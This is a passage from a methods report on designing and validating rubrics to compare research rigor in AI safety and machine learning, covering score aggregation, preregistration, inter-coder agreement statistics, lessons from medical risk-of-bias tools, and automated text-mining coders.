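The rubric also needs separate codes for "not applicable" and "unclear". Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, examined 101 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They checked whether each paper tested its system on data it had not learned from. They found that 66 did, 24 did not, seven were unclear, and the question didn't apply to four. The final tally lists 31 papers as lacking such a test, because it adds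 the seven unclear papers to the 24. Those seven may describe sound experiments badly, but the audit counts them as design faults.

### Navaie's rubric for safety research

Navaie has written a rubric for AI safety and alignment research. It covers eight principles, and a coder scores each one 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly there and 2 if the paper clearly meets a stated threshold. Coders may use the paper, its appendices and any linked material they can access. They may not give credit for the authors' reputation, and an offer of data "on request" earns no credit unless the authors explain how to get access. When in doubt, coders give the lower score. They write a short justification for every score.

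Navaie tried the rubric on eight influential papers, including those that introduced InstructGPT (an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings) and Constitutional AI (Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles). The table shows the average score in each sub-area, with the number of papers in brackets.

| Principle | Main requirements for a 2 | Preference training (4) | Red-teaming and safety evaluation (2) | Interpretability (1) | Robustness (1) |
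|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Enough code and data for real scrutiny, or a documented reason for withholding them | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full reporting | Failures, conflicts of interest and a channel for corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims in proportion to evidence | Clear measures, enough detail and a robustness check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent verification | An outside check, or a release designed to support one | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
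| Care of research files | Stable, versioned files with a named maintainer | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | A threat model, systematic attacks and full results | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncertainty | A structured list of unknowns and a statement of remaining risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision relevance | The limits of the claim and guidance for people who act on it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Navaie draws modest conclusions from this trial, mainly that people can apply the rubric and that it picks up real differences in practice. But four of the eight principles have the same average in every sub-area, so they don't show differences between sub-areas. An item that every paper fails can still reveal something about a field's norms, but it can't help distinguish one group of papers from another.

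Some of the scores are hard to interpret. A paper with strong internal checks but no outside replication or audit gets a 1 for independent verification. Navaie writes that scores on this principle are near zero in every sub-area, although the averages are 0.75, 0, 1 and 1. A yes-or-no item on outside checks would have avoided the confusion.

Full reporting has three parts, covering selective reporting, conflicts of interest and corrections, but the rubric has no rule for combining them. The interpretability and robustness papers each scored 1 on decision relevance, which requires at least a basic disclosure of interests. That disclosure should also earn them a 1 on the conflict-of-interest part of full reporting, yet both scored 0 for full reporting overall. These scores are consistent if the lowest part sets the overall score, but another coder might average the parts and get a different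 result.

The decision relevance criterion no longer closely matches the principle behind it, the eighth in Navaie's list. That principle is about habits of thought, such as appointing a devil's advocate and labelling speculation. A coder can hardly ever see a devil's advocate in a published paper. The rubric mostly scores whether the authors explain how people should use the result, which is easier to see.

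#### Limitations in the pilot and the trial

Navaie has also registered a larger study, in which two coders will score each of at least 30 randomly chosen alignment papers on five yes-or-no markers. The ten-paper pilot is the first part of that study. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations, yet all eight papers in the rubric trial scored 0 on uncertainty. Navaie explains that alignment researchers admit limitations in prose but rarely produce the structured lists that the rubric requires.

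That explains why no paper scored 2, but not why none scored 1. A paper earns a 1 for discussing uncertainty in an unstructured way, and the pilot counted a discussion of limitations only if it went beyond boilerplate. If nine in ten alignment papers include such a discussion, several of the eight should have scored 1. This may be partly because the two samples contain different papers, and the rule about preferring the lower score may also contribute.

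That rule helps coders agree, but it can favour one field. Suppose 10% of the papers in one field and 25% in another are borderline on some item, and half of the borderline papers in each field deserve the higher score. Always choosing the lower score understates the first field's result by 5 percentage points and the second's by 12.5. The sample item has a "doubtful" box so that the team can report the result twice, once with the doubtful papers scored down and once with them scored up.

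#### Checks that come after publication

The pilot's finding of no independent verification is based on what the ten papers themselves cite. Other researchers usually replicate or audit a paper after it is published, too late for it to cite their work, so the marker would miss most such checks even in a field where they are common.

Hardwicke's teams also checked whether later papers citing each article claimed to replicate it. In social science, none did. In psychology, one of 183 articles had a later replication, although ten of 188 articles themselves claimed to include a replication of someone else's work. Outside checks may well be as rare in AI safety as Navaie believes, but on this evidence they are rare in other fields too.

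#### What the scores can support

Like the pilot, the trial included no mainstream papers, so it can't show whether AI safety or machine learning is more rigorous. Its eight papers were well known rather than randomly selected, and two of the four sub-areas contain only one paper each. Navaie did most of the scoring, and a second coder scored only three papers.

Adding mainstream papers would not be enough, because the rubric also needs a "not applicable" code. The interpretability paper scored 0 for red-teaming, although Navaie's own scheme calls for a red-team report only when a paper claims that a method makes systems safer or that a system is fit to release. Most papers on faster training or better image recognition make no such claim, so they would also score 0, and a team could mistake those scores for a lack of rigor.

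### Habits, reporting and length

The same problem arises whenever a team takes an item from the habits of one field. Psychologists register their analysis plans in advance so that they can't choose the analysis that gives the best result. Machine learning researchers hold back a test set, which serves part of the same purpose. An item on only one of these practices would make the other field look careless. The team should write down the error that each item guards against, and ask researchers from both fields how they guard against it. Here the item could be whether anything stopped the researchers from adjusting their analysis to suit the final data, with registered plans and untouched test sets listed as ways to pass.

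The most common design fault that Destefanis and colleagues found in their audit was problematic performance measures, which appeared in 68 of the 101 papers. One of these measures is F1, which combines the share of a system's alarms that are correct with the share of real bugs that it finds. F1 ignores the bug-free components that the system correctly leaves unflagged. That is reasonable for a search engine, where nobody counts the irrelevant pages left out, but misleading when the aim is to sort components into two groups. A team that copied this item into a comparison of other fields would partly be measuring which fields use F1. Another item in the audit would suit other fields better because it records whether readers can tell if a system did better than guessing.

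#### Reporting is not conduct

Coders see only what authors write down. One review examined 56 randomised cancer trials run by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group. In all 56, the group hid the next patient's treatment from the staff enrolling patients, but only 42% of the published papers mentioned this. For 76% of the trials, the group had calculated in advance how many patients it needed, but only 16% of the papers reported the calculation. A coder who read only the papers would have judged the trials much less careful than they were.

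The error can also go in the opposite direction. Of the defect prediction papers, 67 linked to data or code, and 24 of those had at least one dead link.

Fields also differ in how readily authors mention what they did, so the team should word rubric items as "the authors report repeating the experiment" rather than "the authors repeated the experiment", and word its conclusions the same way. It can also choose a random subset of papers in each field and ask their authors what they did. If many safety authors but few machine learning authors turn out to have followed a practice without mentioning it, the published papers were a poor measure of how the fields differ on that practice.

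#### Long papers and short ones

Authors with more pages can report more. Destefanis and colleagues scored each paper on 27 yes-or-no questions about whether someone else could reproduce the work. Longer papers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42. The median score was 56% for journal papers and 43% for conference papers, a difference of about three and a half questions.

Journal papers also had fewer faults overall, with a median of four against five. But when the auditors looked only at faults in experimental design, the difference disappeared. This suggests that journal authors describe their experiments more fully, perhaps because they have more space or reviewers ask for more detail, but don't design them better.

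Conference papers in both fields usually face the same page limit, so length distorts the comparison less than it would between journal articles and blog posts. Coders should read the appendices, which often contain the details that don't fit in the main text. Adjusting the scores statistically for length is riskier, since some papers are long because they report extra checks.

### Adding up the scores

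Readers will want to know which field scored higher, but a total across a rubric's 20 items can hide details, as the defect prediction audit shows. Destefanis and colleagues found 427 issues in the 101 papers, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none.

| Type of issue | Papers |
|---|---|
| No link to code | 82 |
| Problematic performance measures | 68 |
| No account of how much results vary | 59 |
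| Behind a paywall | 50 |
| No comparison with guessing | 43 |
| Low reproducibility score | 42 |
| No link to data | 34 |
| No test on unseen data | 31 |
| Many significance tests without a correction | 18 |

Fifty of the 427 issues are paywalls, which don't affect whether a result is right. A missing link to code can count twice, once by itself and again by lowering the reproducibility score. Only the 46 papers that used significance tests could make the mistake in the last row, and 39% of them did, although it looks like the least common fault in the table.

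The count also doesn't identify what may be the worst papers in the sample. Two contained strange phrases such as "novel insects" instead of "new bugs", a typical sign that someone has disguised copied text with translation software. None of the nine issues covers this, so a fake paper could have the same count as an honest one.

Design faults and reporting faults were almost unrelated across the papers. Someone who knows only that a paper has four issues can't tell whether its experiment is unsound or its authors didn't post their files.

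#### When the scale decides the answer

Medical researchers faced this problem in the 1990s, when they had dozens of scales for rating the quality of clinical trials. In 1999, Jüni and colleagues applied 25 of them to the same 17 trials, which compared a newer form of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery, with the standard form. They used each scale to divide the trials into high and low quality, then checked whether the newer form worked better.

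With six of the scales, the low-quality trials showed a significant advantage for the newer drug and the high-quality trials did not. A reader would conclude that the benefit was a product of bad research. With seven others, the benefit appeared only in the high-quality trials. With the remaining 12, both groups had similar estimates. Among the trials rated high quality, the estimated reduction in clots ranged from 10% to 37%, depending on the scale.

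The total scores had no significant relationship with the size of the drug's effect, but one item did. In trials where the people checking for clots knew which drug each patient had received, the benefit appeared 35% larger on average, although the margin of error ran from 1% to 57%. The totals obscured this relationship because they combined the item with others that made no difference.

Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000), who created one of the scales, objected in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials* that the comparison used the 1991 version of their list, which they had since revised. That is a fair defence of their list, but someone choosing a scale still can't know which total to believe when two scales disagree.

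The scales disagreed partly because they measured different things. *Quality of studies included* points out that many award points for things that don't affect a result's validity. For instance, calculating the required number of patients affects how precise a result is, and clearly describing who could enter the trial helps readers judge which patients the result applies to. Scoring items separately doesn't guarantee a valid measure either, since a later analysis of 276 trials found no relationship between two of the most popular items and the size of the effects.

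#### The case for a single score

A single score chosen in advance still avoids two problems. A team that compares fields on 20 separate items can emphasise those that favour its preferred field. Also, even if the fields were identical, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. Destefanis and colleagues, who weighted all 27 of their reproducibility questions equally, argue that such a score will still reveal large differences, even if readers should be cautious about small ones.

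This works best when the items all measure much the same thing, as those 27 questions do. It works badly for rigor as a whole, because equal weights are themselves a judgement about what matters. Adding up Navaie's averages gives totals out of 16:

| | Preference training | Red-teaming and safety evaluation | Interpretability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 |
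| Red-teaming counted twice (out of 18) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

With equal weights, the red-teaming and evaluation papers come last, although they score highest on the item for testing systems against attack. Counting that item twice ties them with the interpretability papers and puts the robustness papers alone in first place. Both weightings are defensible, especially for research on safety.

Grant and colleagues describe a similar experience with the TOP Factor, which rated journals by adding up their scores on the earlier version of the openness guidelines. They call it a "simplistic cumulative score" because the right standards depend on the type of study and a stricter rule isn't always better.

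A team can keep most of the benefits of a single score by naming two or three main items before it sees any results and treating the rest as background. If it also publishes a total score, it should show whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking.

### Piloting and registering the rubric

Even a carefully worded item will be ambiguous for some papers, and a pilot is the easiest way to find them. Suppose a safety paper reports that an attack worked on 62% of 200 prompts and gives no margin of error. One coder applies the sample item literally and enters 0. Another notices that any reader can work out the margin, which is about 7 percentage points, and enters 2. Both scores are defensible, so the team has to add a sentence to the item. It could keep the 0, because the item measures what authors state, and record separately that the paper gives enough information to calculate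 the margin.

The pilot should include papers from both fields. If the team tests its rubric only on machine learning papers, it will resolve the hard cases that occur in those papers, but coders will have to improvise on safety papers. Items that coders mark "not applicable" far more often in one field are worth rechecking.

Papers from the pilot should not count towards the final result, because the team has adjusted the rules to fit them. Hardwicke and colleagues tested their social science form on 15 articles and excluded them all from the sample. The defect prediction team kept its one training paper, so the audit covers 101 papers instead of the planned 100. Navaie plans to include the ten pilot papers in the full study, where they could make up to a third of the sample.

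After the pilot, the team should register the rubric by placing a dated copy in a public archive before anyone scores the real sample. Mellor, Corker and Whaley explain in *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox* that registration addresses problems such as researchers switching the outcome they report or leaving results out. A team comparing fields could similarly drop an item because a field they expected to be weaker did well on it. The registered plan should therefore include the main items, the rules for "not applicable" and "unclear", and any formula for a total.

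The timing also needs to be clear, as it is for the psychology survey, whose team registered the protocol on 26 September 2018 and began collecting data the next day. According to the published dates, data collection for the social science survey began in May 2018, before the team registered its protocol in July. The team registered an amended protocol the following year and disclosed its departures from the original. Such changes are often necessary, and a dated record lets readers check whether an item changed before or after the scores came in.

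## Checking that coders agree

After registering the rubric, the team has to show that a paper's score doesn't depend on who read it. The usual test is double coding, in which two people score the same papers independently and the team compares their scores before the two coders discuss them.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of papers to which both coders give the same code. It is high whenever one code is very common, even if the coders are guessing. If two coders each entered "yes" for a random 90% of papers without reading any, they would agree on about 82%, because both would enter "yes" for 81% and "no" for 1%.

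Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce if each coder used each code at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

In this invented example, two coders score 100 papers from each of two fields on a yes-or-no item:

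| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 45 | 85 |
| Both coders say no | 45 | 5 |
| Only coder 1 says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only coder 2 says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

For field A, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. For field B, it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The coders disagree on ten papers in each field, but most papers in field B follow the practice, so they would agree much more often by chance in that field.

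#### Why a lower kappa need not mean worse coding

Kappa can differ between fields even when the coders are equally accurate in both. Suppose that each coder correctly codes 95% of the papers that follow a practice and 95% of those that don't, and that the coders make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of papers in any field, but kappa will be 0.81 in a field where half of the papers follow the practice and 0.61 in one where 90% do. A team that saw only the two kappa values might wrongly conclude that its coders were less accurate in the second field.

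The low kappa in field B is still informative. At least one coder said no to 15 of the papers there, and the coders agreed on only five of those. They are not reliable enough for the team to list the papers that lack the practice.

AC1, a statistic developed by Kilem Gwet, estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no item, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of papers coded yes, averaged over the two coders. In field B this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.88. AC1 changes less than kappa when one code dominates, but it can hide a serious failure. If both coders said yes to 90 papers, disagreed on ten and never agreed on a no, AC1 would be 0.89 and kappa would be −0.05. It is safest to publish the four counts so that readers can calculate either statistic.

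Kappa is also imprecise when one code is rare. With 100 papers, its margin of error is about 0.12 in field A and 0.3 in field B. If nearly every paper gets the same code, the agreement expected by chance approaches 100% and kappa becomes almost meaningless.

### Choosing the statistic

The right statistic depends on how many coders score each paper and what kind of scale they use. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives rules for all the cases below except AC1.

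| Design | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| The same two coders score every paper, using yes/no or unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two coders use ordered scores, such as 0, 1 and 2 | Weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Three or more coders, or a rotating panel, give each paper the same number of scores in unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more coders use ordered scores | Krippendorff's alpha |
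| Some scores are missing, or the number of coders varies from paper to paper | Krippendorff's alpha |
| One code applies to nearly every paper | Gwet's AC1, reported beside kappa |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights on a scale from 0 to 2, coders who are one point apart get 75% of the credit for full agreement, and those who are two points apart get none. Suppose two coders agree on 80 papers (30 scored 0, 30 scored 1 and 20 scored 2) and are one point apart on another 20, divided evenly among the four possible combinations. Ordinary kappa is 0.69 and weighted kappa is 0.83. If near misses get 80% credit instead, as in one of the medical studies below, weighted kappa is 0.85. Two weighted kappas are therefore comparable only if the teams used the same weights.

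AC1 doesn't always show high agreement. Kanukula et al. (2024) used Gwet's statistics to test a tool for judging whether missing results could bias a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. Across 42 meta-analyses in nutrition, pairs of assessors had high percent agreement on most items, but the chance-corrected figures varied substantially.

#### The scan of 55 papers

Caban also examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2026, mostly about evaluating AI agents. Only 11 chose a suitable agreement statistic and explained the choice. Another 11 used one that did not fit their design, five gave only percent agreement, and two chose well but gave readers too little help interpreting the result. The other 26 reported no agreement statistic. Caban's headline figure for papers without a chance-corrected statistic is 26, but the five that gave only percent agreement also lack one,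 so the total is 31.

Of the 11 mismatches, five ignored the order of the scores, so a one-point difference counted as much as a four-point difference. Four treated repeated runs of one model as separate raters, which measures the model's consistency with itself. The other two combined Cohen's kappas from many pairs of raters.

These counts don't measure how common such mistakes are in AI research, because Caban chose papers to illustrate different kinds of failure. Five of the 55 papers had no ratings of their own to check. Some mismatches also matter much less than others. For example, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha differed by less than 0.001 on Caban's own data, in which four coders scored every paper.

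To check the scan, Caban and three language models independently coded all 55 papers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 for which statistic a paper reported, but only 0.55 for whether the paper had used it correctly. The four coders' estimates of the share of papers that had used their statistic incorrectly ranged from 61% to 84%. For someone writing a rubric, the most useful result is that coders agreed much more about what a paper stated than about whether its authors had made the right choice, and judgements about those choices often matter most for rigor.

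### Reporting agreement by field and by item

A single kappa for a whole study can be misleading. Suppose two coders believe that machine learning papers usually follow some practice and safety papers usually don't. Without reading anything, each says yes to a random 90% of the machine learning papers and a random 10% of the safety papers. Within each field, they agree on 82% of papers and kappa is zero. But if the team pools equal numbers of papers from both fields, each coder says yes to half the papers, the agreement expected by chance is 50%, and kappa is 0.64. The team would report fairly good agreement and a gap of 80 percentage points between the fields, though both results would come entirely from the coders' shared stereotype.

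Pooling different items causes the same problem, because coders can agree just by knowing which items papers usually fail. Navaie reports a weighted kappa of 0.79 and 83% agreement for his safety rubric, based on three papers scored on eight principles, or 24 pairs of scores. All the papers in the trial scored 0 on full reporting and on uncertainty, so coders who expected this could have matched on six of the 24 pairs without reading closely.

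The sample is also too small to show whether coders agree on any one principle, because each principle has only three pairs of scores. If all 24 pairs were independent, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 64% to 93%. The real uncertainty is greater, because each paper supplied eight of the pairs and those eight are not independent. Navaie warns that the margin of error is wide and that his own team did the scoring, and he plans to add coders from other disciplines. The result shows that a second person can use the rubric, but not that coders outside the team would give the same scores.

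#### A larger audit and a missed target

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, had many more papers. Their audit asks how far the language models that researchers test lag behind the best ones available. The two of them independently coded a sample of papers and had registered a minimum kappa for each item:

| Item | Kappa | Registered minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Subject area | 0.888 | 0.80 |
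| Whether the paper compares the model with people | 0.822 | 0.80 |
| Whether the conclusion is favourable | 0.767 | 0.75 |
| Whether the conclusion is about AI in general | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| Type of task, in 12 categories | 0.692 | 0.75 |
| Main model tested | 0.681 | 0.80 |

Reporting agreement separately for each item shows which items the coders agreed on least. The two coders chose the same main model in 72.3% of the 177 papers that both considered eligible. This item is central to the audit because a paper's lag depends on which model counts as the main one. In the human-coded sample, the median lag was 12.6 points on an index of model capability using the agreed human choices, and 9.8 points using the registered rule, which takes the most capable model tested.

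The registered plan required the team to stop if kappa fell below a minimum, then revise its method and test it again. The team's check gave a kappa of 0.896, so they continued. But the check had replaced both coders' choices of model with a single shared one, which guaranteed agreement in all 158 papers where both had named a model. It therefore measured only whether the coders had named any model at all. Gringras and Salahshoor disclose the mistake and now choose the model by a mechanical rule, but they have not repeated the test with two coders.

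When agreement on the task categories fell short, the researchers merged 12 categories into ten, which raised kappa to 0.755, just above the minimum. Merging is reasonable if nobody needs the lost distinctions, but it did not make any coder more accurate. A team that changes its categories should report the agreement figures from before and after the change.

Passing the minimum doesn't guarantee a stable result either. The item on whether a conclusion is about AI in general passed with 0.760. The audit used software to code most of the papers and corrected its results using the human codes. The corrected share of papers that drew such general conclusions was 50.2% using one coder's codes and 58.6% using the other's. If each coder had scored a different field, that difference of more than eight points could have looked like a difference between the fields.

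### Lessons from medicine

Medical researchers have tested their coding tools far more thoroughly. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, introduced a tool in 2008 for judging the risk that a trial's methods biased its result. Coders rate several features of a trial as low, high or unclear risk, then rate the trial overall.

Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014), in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, trained six people to use the tool on 109 physical therapy trials. Two of them scored each trial independently and then settled their differences. The team compared these agreed ratings with the ones Cochrane's reviewers had published for the same trials.

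| Item | Kappa within the trained team | Kappa between the team and Cochrane reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers generated the random sequence | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Whether they hid the next patient's treatment | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Selective reporting | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Other bias | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Overall rating | 0.55 | 0.02 |

The two groups' overall ratings agreed hardly more than they would have by chance. Cochrane's reviewers rated 66 of 108 trials as high risk, while the trained team rated only 31 of the same trials that way. If each group had rated a different field, one field would have appeared to have about twice as many high-risk trials as the other.

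The trained team had written its own detailed rules, such as rating a trial as high risk for missing data if more than 20% of patients dropped out. These rules probably helped its members agree with one another, but reviewers elsewhere were not using them. Some of the disagreement may also have arisen because the groups judged different parts of the same trial. Twelve of the 17 Cochrane reviews did not clearly say which outcome their ratings referred to.

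Combining an existing audit of machine learning with a separate audit of AI safety is risky because, even if each team reports a good kappa, the difference between their results could come entirely from how the two teams interpreted the rubric.

#### Training and clearer instructions

A newer version of Cochrane's tool has more specific questions, but they were not enough to make coders agree. In *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues had four people with medium to high expertise apply it to 30 trials without practising together. Fleiss' kappa for the overall rating was 0.27.

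Practice and detailed instructions helped in a later study. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (2022), by Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, four coders first assessed five trials and got an overall kappa of −0.15. They then wrote instructions specific to their topic, which took about 40 hours including the practice. Afterwards, kappa was 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other 11, and the average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. These values are imprecise because there were so few trials, but the higher agreement on the 11 trials not used for practice is encouraging.

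da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, tested training in a small experiment. They randomly assigned two inexperienced students to about eight hours of training and two to a one-hour lecture. All four scored 56 trials, and each pair then agreed on its final ratings. Depending on the item, kappa within the trained pair ranged from 0.93 to 1.00, compared with 0 to 0.38 within the other pair. Because each group had only two students, some of this difference may come from the people rather than the training.

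The team also compared each pair's final ratings with those of two experienced coders. The trained pair's kappas ranged from 0.41 to 0.90, and the other pair's from 0.10 to 0.81. Training brought the students much closer to each other than to the experts. Even the agreement with the experts may partly reflect the design, since one of the experts had trained the students.

### What agreement cannot show

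Da Costa's trained students agreed perfectly with each other on one item, whether the people measuring patients' outcomes knew who had received which treatment, but their kappa with the experts was only 0.41. If the experts were right, the students were making the same mistakes, and comparing them only with each other would not have revealed this.

Coders who share a flawed rule can agree consistently and still be wrong. Caban illustrates this with a program that marks answers to the question "What is the capital of France?" If the program looks only for the word "Paris", it will accept every answer that says Paris is not the capital.

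Shared training is a likely source of shared mistakes when coders compare fields. Suppose that 50 of 100 machine learning papers and 50 of 100 AI safety papers search properly for the worst cases. Some of the safety papers describe the search in terms that machine learning researchers seldom use, so two coders from machine learning recognise all 50 searches in their own field but only 30 of the 50 in safety. If both coders miss the same 20, kappa is 1 in both fields, even though the gap of 20 percentage points they find between the fields is false. Two safety researchers could make the opposite mistake, for instance by overlooking ways of guarding against error that are common only in machine learning.

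### Remedies and their limits

#### Coders from both fields

Armijo-Olivo and colleagues recommend that teams include experts in research methods as well as people who know the subject. In a comparison of fields, one coder from each field should score every paper, so that differences between coders don't become differences between fields. This also lets the team see whether coders favour their own field. In an invented example, they find these shares of papers following some practice:

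| | Safety papers | Machine learning papers | Safety lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders from safety | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Coders from machine learning | 50% | 52% | −2 points |
| Average of both groups | 55% | 51% | 4 points |

If coders had scored only papers from their own field, safety would have led by 8 points. Averaging the two groups' scores is fairer, but the average is right only if their errors happen to cancel. The team should publish each group's results separately and check the sentences that coders copied from the papers to see why they disagreed.

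Coders from the two fields may still miss the same faults, because many safety researchers learned their methods in machine learning. A statistician or a clinical trial assessor might notice a fault that both groups accept as normal, but might also misunderstand practices that make sense in AI research.

#### Hiding authors, venue and purpose

Someone who isn't coding can remove names, affiliations, acknowledgements and conference formatting from the papers. This makes it harder for coders to reward a famous lab or mark down a forum post. The team can also keep coders from learning what result it expects. Armijo-Olivo and colleagues did not tell their coders the purpose of the study or show them Cochrane's ratings. When asked afterwards, none of the coders reported looking the ratings up. But four of the six coders also co-wrote the study, so they may have known its purpose.

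The field is much harder to hide, because a paper about whether models deceive their users is obviously about safety. Fanelli had the same difficulty, and knew the papers' disciplines when he coded them. For some items, the team could show coders only a results table and the passage that explains it. But whoever selects the passage decides what counts as evidence, so their choices need checking too. The team can also ask coders to guess each paper's authors, venue and field, to at least find out how well the hiding worked.

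#### Calibration rounds

The rubric's pilot can also serve as a calibration round, in which coders compare the reasons for their scores and clarify the rules. The team should then measure agreement on new papers, before the coders discuss them, because coders will agree on scores they have already settled together.

Coders can also start to apply the rules differently during a long project, so it helps to have them all score the same few papers at intervals. If they change a rule after discussing these papers, someone has to rescore the earlier papers under the new rule. Otherwise, a team that finishes one field before starting the other will have judged the two by different standards. Scoring papers from both fields in a random order avoids most of this problem.

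During practice, coders can pick up the trainer's opinions as easily as they clear up misunderstandings. If one person from each field helps lead the discussion, coders can hear both interpretations, although the more senior leader's may still prevail.

#### Settling disagreements

When coders disagree, the team usually needs one final code. The coders can discuss the paper, or an adjudicator, a third person, can decide between them. Discussion takes little effort, but the more confident coder may prevail, and another team might still reach a different answer, as the comparison with Cochrane's reviewers shows.

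Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to have an independent third reviewer settle disagreements between the two coders. Instead, a language model applied the rubric under the direction of Gringras, who was one of the coders. This doesn't prove the decisions favoured him, but an adjudicator should be independent of both coders. Ideally, the adjudicator would read both coders' reasons without knowing who wrote them. The team should publish the original codes along with the final ones, and report how often each coder's view prevailed in each field.

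An adjudicator who reads only the disputed papers will never see the mistakes that both coders made. In the example where two machine learning researchers missed the same 20 searches, the adjudicator would have nothing to review. Adding a random sample of papers the coders agreed on gives the adjudicator a chance to find such errors, especially if the adjudicator has a different background from the coders.

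#### Recording each coder's prior view

Before seeing any papers, each coder can write down which field they expect to score higher and by how much, along with where they trained and who employs them. The team can then compare these expectations with the codes. If coders expected different fields to score higher, and each gave higher scores to the field they expected, readers should put little weight on the average.

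With only two coders, this comparison can't separate the effect of their expectations from any other difference between them. Six or eight coders would give better evidence, but they would need more practice to apply the rules the same way. Some coders may also report a neutral view because it seems more professional. A dated record of their expectations is still useful if they all expected the same result, because a high kappa among them is then weak evidence that the result is right.

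## Using software and language models as coders

Coding by hand keeps samples small. Minozzi and colleagues' coders took 41 minutes per trial even after practice, and at that pace one person would need about 230 hours to score 340 papers once. Software can score thousands of papers without fatigue, but it can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times. If it makes that mistake more often in one field than in the other, a larger sample will only make the false difference look more certain.

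### Rule-based tools

The simplest automated coders search a paper's text for set phrases. *Assessment of transparency indicators across the biomedical literature* (Serghiou, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 2021) used this method to detect five practices: sharing data, sharing code, disclosing conflicts of interest, disclosing funding and registering a protocol. It covered 2.75 million open-access articles, whereas Iqbal and colleagues had coded 441 articles by hand.

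The team checked the rules against human codes for some of the papers. Sensitivity is how often a coder detects a practice when a paper has it, and specificity is how often the coder marks it absent when the paper lacks it. Specificity was about 98% for funding disclosure and above 98% for the other four practices. Sensitivity was above 95% for three practices but only 76% for data sharing and 59% for code sharing, partly because the rules overlooked files in supplements and in less popular repositories. The rules found shared data in 8.9% of articles. After correcting for errors, the team estimated that 14.5% shared data, with an uncertainty range of 11.0% to 18.8%.

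The team also reports results by field, but warns that the rules may be more or less accurate in some fields than they are on average. Some differences are large enough that uneven accuracy is unlikely to be the only cause. The rules found shared data in 29% of biology articles and 7% of medical ones. If the true rates were equal, the rules must have missed about three-quarters of the medical articles that share data, even if they missed none of the biology ones.

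Smaller differences are much less reliable. Conflict-of-interest statements appeared in 81.4% of articles on health services and 77.4% of articles in other fields, and the margin of error puts this gap between 3.9 and 4.2 points. That margin accounts for chance but not for errors by the software. If the software's rules caught 99% of the statements in health services and 94% elsewhere, that difference in detection could account for the whole gap.

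#### A validation with swapped labels

Sofi-Mahmudi, Raittio and Uribe (2023), in *Transparency of COVID-19-related research*, applied the same tool to research on COVID-19 and checked 100 articles by hand. They report a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.62 for detecting open data. Taken literally, this specificity means the tool wrongly flagged 38% of the articles without open data. Since most articles don't share data, at that rate it would have flagged about a third of all articles, but it flagged only 11% of the research articles.

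The figures make sense if 13 of the 100 articles shared data and the tool found eight of them but wrongly flagged four of the other 87. The five misses and four false flags add up to the nine errors that the study reports, and eight out of 13 is 0.62. The two labels therefore appear to be swapped, with 0.62 being the sensitivity. Because only 13 articles shared data, the confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 0.32 to 0.86, so the tool may be no worse on COVID-19 papers than on others.

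#### A score for rigor

The Rigor and Transparency Index combines many automated checks into a score out of ten. In version 2.0, which Menke, Eckmann and colleagues (2022) describe in *Establishing Institutional Scores With the Rigor and Transparency Index*, up to five points depend on how many of the expected practices the software finds. The other five depend on whether authors identify materials such as antibodies precisely enough for others to obtain them.

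The index always counts randomization, blinding and a sample size calculation toward a paper's score. A machine learning paper based on five training runs on a public dataset would lose points for omitting blinding, even where blinding would make no sense. The software also scans only the methods section, so it can miss how many participants dropped out, which authors often report elsewhere. Menke and colleagues found that chemistry departments tend to score lower than psychiatry departments, and they advise against comparing fields.

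There is some evidence that the index measures useful detail. In a project that repeated well-known cancer studies, the replication papers averaged 7.6 on the index and the original papers 3.4. But the replicators had set out to document their methods fully, so the difference is evidence that the index measures reporting. It doesn't show that results in high-scoring papers are more likely to be right.

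### Counting mistakes with a language model

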